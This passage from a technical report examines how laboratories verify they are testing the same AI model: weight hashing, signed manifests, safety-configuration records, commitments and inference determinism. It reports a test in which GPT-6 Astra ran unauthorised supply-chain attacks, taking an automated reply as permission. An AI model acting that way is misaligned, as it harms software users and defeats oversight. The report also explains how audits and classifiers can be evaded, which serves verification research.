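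But everyone must agree on this canonical form, which involves many decisions. Some programs store three of a layer's matrices as one tensor, and others store them separately. Some store a matrix transposed. Many models use the same matrix to process input tokens and to predict output tokens, and a file may contain it once or twice. Even zero has two floating-point representations, positive and negative, which are equal as numbers but differ in one bit. If two laboratories decide any of these points differently, the check will again raise false alarms.

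A form that ignores too much is more dangerous than one that ignores too little, because it can hide real differences. If the laboratories left out the names and sorted the tensors by digest, somebody could swap two layers of the same shape and change what the model computes without changing the final digest. A tensor digest also leaves out everything in the file that isn't a tensor. An older format based on Python's "pickle" can carry executable code, which was one reason for creating safetensors. Laboratories should therefore compare file digests first and use tensor digests to investigate a mismatch. They should also compare the configuration file, since the same tensors can compute something different under another architecture.

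Widely used tools don't yet offer a canonical form. Sigstore's documentation mentions the possibility of hashing tensors, but the tool supports only files and parts of files. Gan and Ghodsi come closer with a system that hashes tensors after they are loaded into GPU memory, where file boundaries no longer exist, and can give a digest for each layer. They got identical digests on four types of NVIDIA GPU. Another laboratory would still have to use the same piece size, hash function and order of layers to reproduce the digests.

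### Quantised, merged and adapted models

Quantisation changes the values of the weights, so a quantised copy should have a different digest under any canonical form. So should a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further for a particular purpose. CoSAI wants producers to issue a new signature for every derivative. But a new digest alone doesn't show which model the copy came from, and a laboratory that tested the original will want to know that.

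A record of the conversion can link the converted weights to the originals. It should contain the digests of the input and output, the conversion program's name, version and settings, and any sample text the program used to decide how to round. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a second laboratory can repeat the conversion and compare digests. Otherwise, the second laboratory must trust whoever did the conversion or settle for an approximate comparison.

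*modelDNA* (2026) compares two models approximately, by sampling weights from each and scoring their similarity. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.998 against its 16-bit original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The method read only 149 MB of the copy's 4.4 GB. Such a high score is strong evidence that one model was derived from the other, but it can't establish that nobody altered the copy afterwards. The positions the method reads depend on the tensors' identity, not their contents, so someone who knew the method could edit only the weights it doesn't read.

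Adapters create a different problem. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer leaves a large matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. The adapted model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the shared inner dimension of A and B, and α is a scaling factor. An operator can keep the adapter in a separate file and apply it whenever the model runs. The original weight files then still match those of the unadapted model perfectly, and a laboratory that compared only those would miss the adapter altogether. Spoczynski and Melara therefore argue that verification should cover the base model and the adapter and tie the two together.

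The operator can also merge the adapter by computing W′ and saving it as an ordinary matrix. Merging changes the digest, and two honest merges of the same adapter might not match because two programs may round the sums slightly differently. The conversion record should list the digests of both the base model and the adapter. People also merge models by averaging their weights, and the record should then list each parent model's digest and the proportions used.

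### Signed manifests

Two laboratories can compare manifests directly, but thousands of users can't each contact the developer. The developer can instead sign the manifest and publish it once for everyone. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has standardised a way to do this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which contains a list of files with their hashes and a signature that covers the whole list. The signature is detached, meaning it is stored in a separate file, so the developer can sign a model in any format without altering it.

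To check a model, a user's software verifies the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Red Hat demonstrates this on Granite, a small model from IBM. The check succeeds on the complete model and fails after someone deletes the configuration file, even though the weights are unchanged.

Developers can sign with a plain key, a certificate they made themselves, or a certificate from their company's certificate authority or a public one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes another option, "keyless" signing, in which the developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore enters each of these signatures in a public transparency log. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the hashing scheme is the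 same for every type of key. Two organisations that sign the same files with different keys can therefore still compare their lists of digests.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025). NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run one command, which stops with an error if anything doesn't match. The certificate comes from NVIDIA's website, so a cautious laboratory might confirm it by another route in case an attacker has taken over the site.

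The example in those instructions is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published these files and that they haven't changed since, but not that they match Meta's release. A laboratory would have to compare the files' tensor digests with those of Meta's own files, or find a record of what NVIDIA changed.

Signatures can also tie other statements to a digest. CoSAI describes signed claims that a model has a certain property, such as a score on a particular test. An evaluator could sign a statement that the model with a given digest refused 78.5% of a set of requests, and anyone with the files could confirm that the result applied to those files. They would still have to decide whether to trust the evaluator.

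A valid signature does not show that a model is safe, because a developer can sign a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one. CoSAI says that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A signature also does not reveal tampering that happened before the signing. Google, which helped build the signing software, says it assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. That assumption may not hold, as ByteDance found when an intern sabotaged some of its internal models. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could change the weights in between.

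A signature also doesn't show that anyone is running the signed files. Someone could replace them after the check but before the computer loads them. Checking just before loading narrows that gap, and hashing the copy in GPU memory narrows it further, but both work only if the person doing the check is honest. Sharif's proposed internet standard treats signing weights and attesting a deployed model as separate items.

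### Proving possession

Knowing a model's digest doesn't prove possession of the weights, because digests are meant to be shared. A company that gives an auditor the correct digest may have computed it from the files, or it may have copied it from a public manifest. It may also have deleted the weights a year ago and kept only the 64-character digest.

If the auditor also has the weights W, it can test whether the company has them by sending it a fresh random value r. The company must return H(r ‖ W), the hash of r followed by the weights, and the auditor compares this with the same hash computed from its own copy. A hash function such as SHA-256 processes its input in order, and each internal state depends on the previous one. Because r comes first, the company has to process all 800 GB after it learns r. A 256-bit r has far too many possible values for the company to have computed the answers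 in advance.

The order of the inputs matters. If the auditor asked for H(W ‖ r), with the random value last, a dishonest company could hash the weights once, save the hash function's internal state, and delete the weights. When r arrived, the company could continue from the saved state and get the correct answer. For SHA-256 that state is 32 bytes, so the company could pass every future test while storing almost nothing.

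*Careful with Composition*, by Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton, uses a storage test of this kind as an example in a wider argument about cryptographic proofs. It proves the test secure for an ideal hash function, which has no internal state to save, and then shows that the test is easily broken with typical real hash functions.

Putting r first isn't enough for a tree hash. If r affects only the first piece, the digests of all the other pieces stay the same from one challenge to the next. A company could keep only the first piece and the 20 neighbouring digests on its path to the root, and still answer every challenge. BLAKE3 has this weakness in its ordinary mode because it uses a tree internally. The random value r has to enter the hash of every piece, which BLAKE3's keyed mode achieves if the auditor uses r as the key.

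An auditor that will have the weights only temporarily can prepare for later tests. While it has them, it computes the answers to, say, a hundred random values and keeps the list secret. It can then use each value for one test.

An auditor who has only the Merkle root can ask the company for randomly chosen pieces and their proofs. If the company has lost 1% of the pieces, it will pass a test of 300 pieces with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Such a test takes little computation and detects large losses, but it would almost certainly miss a change to one piece out of 763,000. It also reveals 300 MiB of the weights to the auditor, which a developer of a secret model might refuse to allow.

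None of these tests shows where the weights are. *Composable and Robust Outsourced Storage* (Badertscher and Maurer, 2017) proved that a basic hash-based audit of a storage provider is insecure without additional assumptions, even with an ideal hash function. In practice, a company without the weights could forward r to a partner who has them and pass on the reply. A deadline would hardly help, because computing the reply takes minutes and forwarding a message takes a fraction of a second.

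A correct response also does not show which model customers get. A company could keep the audited files on one disk to answer the auditor's challenges while serving customers a cheaper quantised copy.

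## How is the safety configuration brought into the comparison?

Two laboratories can hold identical weights and still test systems that behave very differently. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, so a digest of the weights would be the same for both. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with new safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives the safeguards as the reason for the separate names.

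The new safeguards are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) and the development of frontier AI. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the cyber safeguard screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the numbers inside the model as it runs. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block. When a request to Fable is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A program that uses the main API gets only a reason for the refusal, unless its developer has opted in to this fallback.

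The safeguards make a very large difference on cyber tests. In one test, which requires turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic gives no separate figure for Fable 5 because the classifiers fired so consistently that it considers Fable's cyber performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. According to the launch post, however, the classifiers stop Fable from making any progress on such tasks. Both statements are probably right, since a tester would get about 8.8% by counting the fallback model's answers and roughly zero by counting every block as a failure.

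On ordinary harmful requests, the system prompt matters more. Anthropic sent both models requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of them and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. With a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, Fable's rate rose to 98.51%. This cut the share of harmful responses by about half, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. A laboratory that sent only general requests could easily mistake Fable for Mythos, since more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback.

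The two names don't cover every configuration either. Anthropic also planned a version for biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards in place. The launch post calls this version Fable 5 in one paragraph and Mythos 5 in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again describes one model in two configurations.

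Evaluators often switch safeguards off on purpose. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without authorisation, slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers meant to block this activity. The model often asked for permission first, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The 29.2% is therefore the rate for Astra's weights with the classifiers off and that reply in place of a human, not for the public product.

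### An inventory of components

The components outside the weights are data, code and policy. Data is fixed content, which a laboratory can hash directly. For code, the laboratory should record a version and a digest. Policy is a decision about who may do what. The laboratory can hash the policy document, but it also needs a record of the code that enforces the policy, because the code may not match the document.

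| Component | Possible effect on a safety result | Kind | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | More or fewer refusals | Data | Exact text, with placeholders for parts such as the date |
| Chat template | A hidden default prompt, or confusion over who is speaking | Code | Template file |
| Tokenizer | Different tokens from the same text | Data | Vocabulary and splitting rules |
| Input and output classifiers | Blocked requests or answers | Data and code | Weights, instructions and software version |
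| Classifier thresholds | More or fewer blocks | Data | Each number, and the action after a block |
| Tool permissions | Harmful actions as well as harmful advice | Policy and code | Each tool's version, description and limits |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | More varied answers, or longer reasoning before a reply | Data | Every value, including defaults |
| Routing | An answer from a different model | Code and policy | The rules and every model they can lead to |
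| Account-specific rules | Stricter or looser treatment of some users | Policy | The rules and any flags on the tester's account |

Several of these are harder to record than they look. Some chat templates insert a standard system prompt when the tester supplies none, so "no system prompt" can mean either that the model received the standard prompt or that it received none. Many system prompts include today's date, so a digest of the finished text changes daily. Hashing the text with a placeholder for the date avoids this, provided the laboratory separately records the date it used.

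A probe reads the internals of one particular model, so the record has to link the probe to that model's weights. Anthropic ran a public contest in which outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to get past its cyber safeguards. The contest used Opus 4.8, with the same classifier as Fable 5 but a probe trained on Opus. Anthropic acknowledges the two setups are similar but not identical. A private contest on Fable itself drew only 2,000 submissions, so most of the contest evidence about Fable's safeguards comes from a related configuration.

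A routing rule can refer to a model by a name that later means a different model. Fable's fallback is the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 when Fable launched. Each new Opus can therefore change the answers Fable's users get to cyber questions, even if Fable's own weights, prompt and classifiers stay the same. A record that contains only "most recent Opus" would be identical before and after such a change, so it should also give the fallback model's version and, where possible, its digest.

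A safety test may trigger account-specific rules that change its results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI trained the model to refuse more when a user's account carries a high-risk flag. The model also applies stricter rules to users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, and another safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. If an auditor sends a thousand dangerous requests from one account, that account could be flagged halfway through. The model would then refuse more in the second half of the test than in the first, and a colleague with a new account would not be able to reproduce the extra refusals. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that hosted services assemble a configuration at the time of each request. A full record therefore needs both the rules for assembling the configuration and the configuration they produced for the tester's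 account.

Some safeguards are not on any standard list, so an inventory should include an entry for anything else that alters the prompt or the computation, and the provider should have to write "none" if there is nothing. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that users could not see, aimed at people developing rival frontier models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's original description, which mentions altered prompts and steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in some direction). After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced this safeguard within 48 hours with a visible fallback to Opus. If one laboratory had tested Fable before the replacement and another had tested it after, the name and weights would have been the same but the safeguards would have differed.

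### A manifest for two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B run the same model behind the same cyber classifier. The classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. A sets the threshold at 0.5 and B at 0.7, so a request that scores 0.6 reaches the model only at B. The laboratories have noticed that the model gives harmful answers more often at B and want to know why.

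Each writes a short record for every component, hashes the records and lists the digests. The digests here are invented and cut to four characters:

| Record | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4be1 | 4be1 |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 90c7 | 90c7 |
| System prompt | d25a | d25a |
| Classifier weights | 38f4 | 38f4 |
| Classifier settings | 77a0 | e3c9 |
| Tools | 06bd | 06bd |
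| Sampling and reasoning | b812 | b812 |
| Routing and account rules | 5f3e | 5f3e |
| Whole manifest | 1f6d | c052 |

The last row, which is the digest of all the rows above it, differs, and the only other mismatch is in the classifier settings. The laboratories then need to look at only one record each. JSON, a common text format for settings, might give them these:

A: `{"threshold": 0.50, "classifier": "cyber-3", "on_block": "refuse"}`

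B: `{"classifier":"cyber-3","on_block":"refuse","threshold":0.7}`

The records differ in formatting as well as in the threshold. A's program put spaces after the punctuation, listed the fields in a different order and wrote a number with a trailing zero. Each of these changes the digest without changing what the JSON means. If B lowered its threshold to 0.5, the two settings would be identical but the digests would still differ.

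Canonical encoding removes such differences by allowing only one way to write each record. RFC 8785, a published specification for JSON, deletes the optional spaces, sorts the fields by name, and writes every number and character in a single standard form. Both laboratories convert their records before hashing them:

A: `{"classifier":"cyber-3","on_block":"refuse","threshold":0.5}`

B: `{"classifier":"cyber-3","on_block":"refuse","threshold":0.7}`

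Now the digests differ only because the thresholds do, and they will match as soon as B changes its setting.

RFC 8785 doesn't convert all the different ways of writing the same setting into one form. The number 0.5, the text "0.5" and the number 50 (for 50%) produce three different digests. If A omits the temperature because it uses the default, and B writes the default out, their records won't match. RFC 8785 also keeps lists in their original order because the order may matter. The laboratories must therefore agree to sort the list of permitted tools themselves before computing the digest. To avoid these mismatches, they need a shared template that fixes the field names, units and compulsory fields.

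The parties shouldn't tidy the system prompt in the same way. An extra space or a different kind of line break can change the tokens the model receives, so a mismatch in the prompt may be a real difference. RFC 8785 leaves text content unchanged, which is right for prompts.

Existing tools could do most of what is needed to include the safety configuration in the comparison. A laboratory could save its safety settings as one more file in the signed format that Maruseac and colleagues describe. The format also has an optional section for custom fields, though in June 2025 they described support for it as still to come. The industry lacks an agreed template for what to record.

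The test program should generate the manifest from the settings it has loaded, because settings copied from a plan or a colleague's notes may be wrong. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on a set of health questions nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Anyone who compared a manifest with the intended settings could have found the mistake, though the manifest wouldn't have prevented it.

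### Hiding settings that are easy to guess

A and B can show each other their records, but a developer that publishes a manifest for everyone may want to keep its thresholds secret. An ordinary digest won't hide them, because a threshold has so few possible values. An attacker who knows the rest of the record can find a threshold set in steps of 0.001 by trying at most 1,000 values, which takes a laptop a few milliseconds.

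Uncertainty about the other fields adds little protection. Twenty possible classifier versions and three possible actions after a block bring the total to 60,000 combinations, which are still trivial to search. A long system prompt is much harder to guess from scratch, but someone with a suspected leaked copy can hash it to check whether it is genuine.

The remedy is a separate commitment for each field. The developer picks a long random number, called a salt, computes

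c = H(salt, field name, value)

and publishes c. With a 128-bit salt, an attacker who wanted to try every possibility would face 1,000 × 2^128 combinations, or about 3 × 10^41. The field name has to be part of the input. Otherwise a developer could commit to the number 0.5 and later present it as a classifier threshold to one auditor and as a temperature to another.

Each field also needs its own salt. If a developer used one salt for the whole manifest and gave it to an auditor to check the biology threshold, the auditor could then find the cyber threshold in another 1,000 trials. With separate salts, the developer can hand over only the biology threshold and its salt. The auditor recomputes c, confirms that it appears in the published manifest, and learns nothing about the other fields. Cryptographers call this selective disclosure. SD-JWT, a format for digital credentials, uses the same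 construction to let people prove one fact about themselves, such as their age, without showing the whole document. For a manifest with thousands of fields, a Merkle tree can keep the published value short.

If A and B each choose their own salts, their commitments can't be compared directly, because they will differ even when every setting is the same. A developer that supplies both laboratories can solve this by giving them the same salts, so that equal settings produce equal commitments. But anyone who holds the salt can guess the setting, so this works only between parties who could be trusted with the threshold anyway.

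The developer must also decide whether to reuse salts when it updates the configuration. If it keeps the salt for every unchanged field, outsiders can see which fields changed. An auditor could use this to rerun only the relevant tests, but it might also help an attacker who wants to know whether the cyber classifier has been replaced. Using fresh salts for every field hides which ones changed, but the developer must then reopen the fields to show an auditor that most of them are unchanged.

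A commitment can't reveal a component that the developer left out of the manifest. If the manifest has no entry for steering vectors, every commitment in it may open correctly even though the service uses steering vectors. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on the required fields, including those usually filled in as "none".

### Components that keep changing

A laboratory could hash each of the components described so far once, but other parts of the safety configuration vary. Providers may update classifiers every day, search tools return whatever is on the web at the time, and human reviewers make their own decisions. Anthropic describes its Fable results as a snapshot of early June 2026 because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. It had also tuned the launch classifiers to be overcautious and said it would refine them later.

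One option is to pin the component, which means holding one version fixed during the test. This gives the cleanest comparison, and it is simple for a classifier because the provider can keep a copy of the old version for testers. It would be a bad rule for the public service, because a provider that had promised to freeze its classifier for six months would have to break the promise or leave a known vulnerability unfixed. Anthropic, for example, expects its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them quickly if somebody publishes a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that works on most tasks.

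Laboratories can keep live retrieval constant by saving the search results from the first run and replaying them in the second. But the model may search for something else the second time, and the saved results won't cover it. Replaying saved results also makes the test less realistic. OpenAI explains that UK AISI gave an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, live internet access during testing so that it could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. Human reviewers are even harder to keep constant, because a laboratory can fix their written instructions but two reviewers may apply them differently.

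The provider can also let the component change and record each update. It gives every classifier version a digest and a start time, and attaches the current digest to each answer. If a laboratory sends 10,000 requests over five days and the classifier changes twice, the laboratory can group the results by the three versions and check whether the refusal rate changed. For retrieval, the provider can store a digest of every page the model read. For human review, it can log when a reviewer intervened and what the reviewer decided.

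Such a log would have helped with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and regulators on two continents took action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem. A log would have identified both versions, but it wouldn't have shown whether the fix worked. To check that, somebody still has to rerun at least a sample of the tests after each update.

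The parties can also agree on a permitted range, within which a change doesn't invalidate earlier results. This works well for a threshold, because a classifier that blocks at 0.5 blocks everything it would have blocked at 0.7, and more. If two laboratories agree to stay between those values, they can test single requests at both ends and expect the number blocked at any setting in between to fall between the two results. An AI agent that tries something else after a block is less predictable, so its success rate at a setting in between might fall outside the range measured at the two ends.

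A range of thresholds is of little use after the provider retrains the classifier, since the new version may give a score of 0.5 to quite different requests. The range should then apply to performance. The parties might require every new version to block at least 98% of a fixed set of attacks and at most 1% of a set of harmless requests. The provider must not have access to the test sets, or it could train the classifier to pass them. A range can also cover human review, for instance by requiring a response within 15 minutes. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra alerts people who can stop the model's work, and how much harm they prevent presumably depends on how fast they respond.

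Pinning the safety configuration is usually worth the trouble for a joint test that lasts a few days, but it isn't realistic for a product that stays on sale for a year. For such a product, a log of updates combined with a performance range would let the provider repair its safeguards quickly and give auditors a definite point at which to retest.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Developers can reasonably object that a detailed record of their safeguards would help people evade them. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could test millions of phrasings without the developer noticing, then send only the ones that got through. Participants in Anthropic's contests had no API access for automated attacks and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both limits as reasons for caution about the good results, which implies that attackers without them would do better.

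Attackers also seem to benefit from knowing the exact version of the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, developed a way past an earlier version and then needed five days of work to adapt it to the launch version. Publishing full prompts, classifier weights and thresholds would save attackers some of that time.

A comparison needs only the commitments, and an attacker can't use a salted commitment to a threshold to test phrasings. Publishing the commitments would reveal the list of fields and the dates of updates. Anthropic already publishes the subjects its classifiers cover, the two-stage design and what happens after a block, and an attacker can also discover an update by noticing that an old trick has stopped working. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep the contents of the record secret, but a weak reason to refuse to publish commitments to them.

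Auditors need to see some of the contents, and each auditor who holds them adds to the risk of a leak. Selective disclosure reduces the damage a leak could do, since a biology auditor never receives the cyber settings. A developer could also publish a threshold and its salt after retiring the classifier, so that anyone could check what it had told auditors at the time. It should wait longer before releasing the classifier itself, because a successor trained on similar data may have similar weaknesses, and five days is not long to adapt an attack.

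## Do identical weights and settings produce identical behaviour?

Two laboratories with identical weights and settings can get different answers to the same prompt, even when every digest in their manifests matches. Some of the difference may be deliberate. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the serving software uses the scores to choose the next token. At a temperature above zero, the software also uses random numbers to make the choice, so that answers vary. Laboratories can reproduce this variation by starting the random number generator from the same seed, which makes it produce the same sequence.

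At a temperature of zero, the software uses no random numbers and always picks the token with the highest logit. Answers still often vary, because rounding makes the logits differ slightly from run to run.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic:

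(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The gap is tiny because 64-bit numbers keep about 16 digits. With only three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if we add the two 4s first, we get 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits, although GPUs usually hold running totals in a more precise format and round them afterwards. (Integer addition is exact in any order, which is why some cryptographic proof systems use integers.)

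In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. A model computes its logits through a long chain of sums, many with thousands of terms, so the order of addition can affect the result at many points.

### What changes the order

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the kernels (small GPU programs for single operations) that run a language model normally add numbers in a fixed order, even though the GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab therefore argues that the cores' timing is mostly not why identical runs give different outputs, though people often blame it. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

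A server processes requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel may split a sum of 100 numbers into five groups of 20, add up each group on a separate core, and then add the five subtotals. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a popular program for serving models.

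A customer's answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the service, but apparently not on what they write. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, varied both and found that the contents of the other requests never affected the output of the request being tested.

The number of GPUs can also affect a model's output. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so operators often use tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds part of every matrix and the GPUs add their partial results together. Changing the number of GPUs changes those sums. Pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU holds complete layers and passes its results to the next, doesn't change the order of addition. Cankaya got identical results from one, two and four GPUs using pipeline parallelism.

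Different GPU models add numbers in different groupings, which are fixed in the chip, and they approximate functions such as exponentials differently. Two cards of the same GPU model gave identical results in Cankaya's tests. The effects of software updates are less predictable. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed an AI model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the same type of GPU.

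Most of these differences don't change the output text, because a small change in the logits matters only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. But once the model generates a different token, that token becomes part of its input and affects everything it generates afterwards. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found that most verdicts on refusals stay the same despite this. Long chains of reasoning are more fragile. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences in early tokens could lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought and affect its accuracy.

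### Making answers repeat

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the answers give Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Since there were 80 distinct answers in total, the larger group must have split repeatedly after that.

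The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest operation to make batch-invariant was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250, or into a different number of groups when more cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size at 256, so it always divides them into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

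The lab measured how much deterministic software slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, which is 62% longer than with the usual software. Matrix multiplication lost only about 20% of its speed, and the lab attributes much of the slowdown to attention code that nobody had yet optimised heavily.

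Later measurements of how much determinism slows inference vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when only one of eleven requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more delay with kernels written for one generation of NVIDIA GPUs. DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the deterministic kernels behind its V4 models, according to Cankaya. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast standard kernels and pads each batch to control its shape, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels across three large models.

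These figures come from different models, hardware and traffic, and mostly from people promoting their own systems, so we can't use them to rank the methods. But they suggest that the slowdown depends more on engineering than on any basic limit. An evaluator could tolerate even the 62% slowdown for a test lasting a few days, while a commercial provider with millions of customers would presumably want one closer to 2%.

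A setting labelled "deterministic" may also fail to produce identical results. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state give bitwise-identical logits at every position in every observed run. It varied conditions such as the batch size, how the server split up long prompts, and whether the server reused saved work from earlier prompts. Both SGLang's deterministic mode and the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program, produced mismatches. Laboratories that rely on such a mode should therefore test it under the conditions they will use.

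### Checking an answer by running it again

If a model's answers can be reproduced, someone who holds the weights can check what a service ran. The provider records the input, output, seed and software version for each answer. A verifier picks some of the records, repeats the computation on hardware it trusts and compares the results. A customer without the weights cannot use this method, so closed models need a verifier whom the developer trusts with them.

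The verifier doesn't have to repeat everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the provider answered a million requests or a billion. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but unlikely to catch one that gives a different model to ten selected people. The calculation also assumes that the verifier can recognise a false record, which depends on how closely the two results have to match.

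### Exact matching

The strictest rule requires every bit of the recomputed values to match. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an exact match is possible without special kernels or slower settings. The proposal is meant for agreements between rival states, where one side may use any mismatch that inspectors allow to conceal cheating.

Cankaya ran several families of models with unmodified software and got bitwise-identical results whenever the conditions stayed the same. The provider therefore has to record:

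- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the quantised form that the service uses
- the arrangement of the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step of generation

Only the last of these changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. Servers that process prompts and generate answers in the same batch need to record a little more. The exceptions were certain kernels for integer-quantised weights, in which the order of addition depended on which core finished first. In one case, switching to another kernel for the same weights fixed the problem.

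The provider can store a hash of the last layer's values for the last token of a long sequence, rather than saving all the values inside the model. This works because the last layer's values at that token depend on nearly everything computed before them. The verifier repeats the computation and compares hashes.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In one test on the small model Qwen3-4B, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values of an attention block. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about three server processors. Including the overhead of imitating the GPU raises the estimate to at least 30. By the same calculation, the largest workload in the paper, 32,000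 sequences of 100,000 tokens a day, would need at least 2,750.

The imitation covers only running a model, not training one, and so far only on NVIDIA hardware. It does not yet cover models with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only part of the network. Most frontier models have these layers, but Cankaya expects them to need no new kinds of arithmetic. The five records may also reveal more about a company's infrastructure than it wants a rival or a regulator to know.

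### Matching within a tolerance

A verifier who lacks those records, or wants to compare providers with different hardware, has to accept small differences. Accepting them also allows a faster check, in which the verifier processes all the tokens of the existing answer at once instead of generating them one by one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this increases throughput three to five times. Processing tokens together changes the rounding, so a verifier who wants an exact match must repeat the original steps, unless the kernels round the same way in both cases.

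Any tolerance leaves room for undetected changes. Suppose GPUs running the same weights and settings differ by up to 5% on some internal value, and the verifier accepts any difference within 5%. A provider that alters the weights enough to shift the value by 3% will pass, and it can measure the shift beforehand to make sure. If the verifier averages over many answers, an alteration that affects one prompt in 10,000 will hardly move the average, even if it drastically changes the answer to that prompt.

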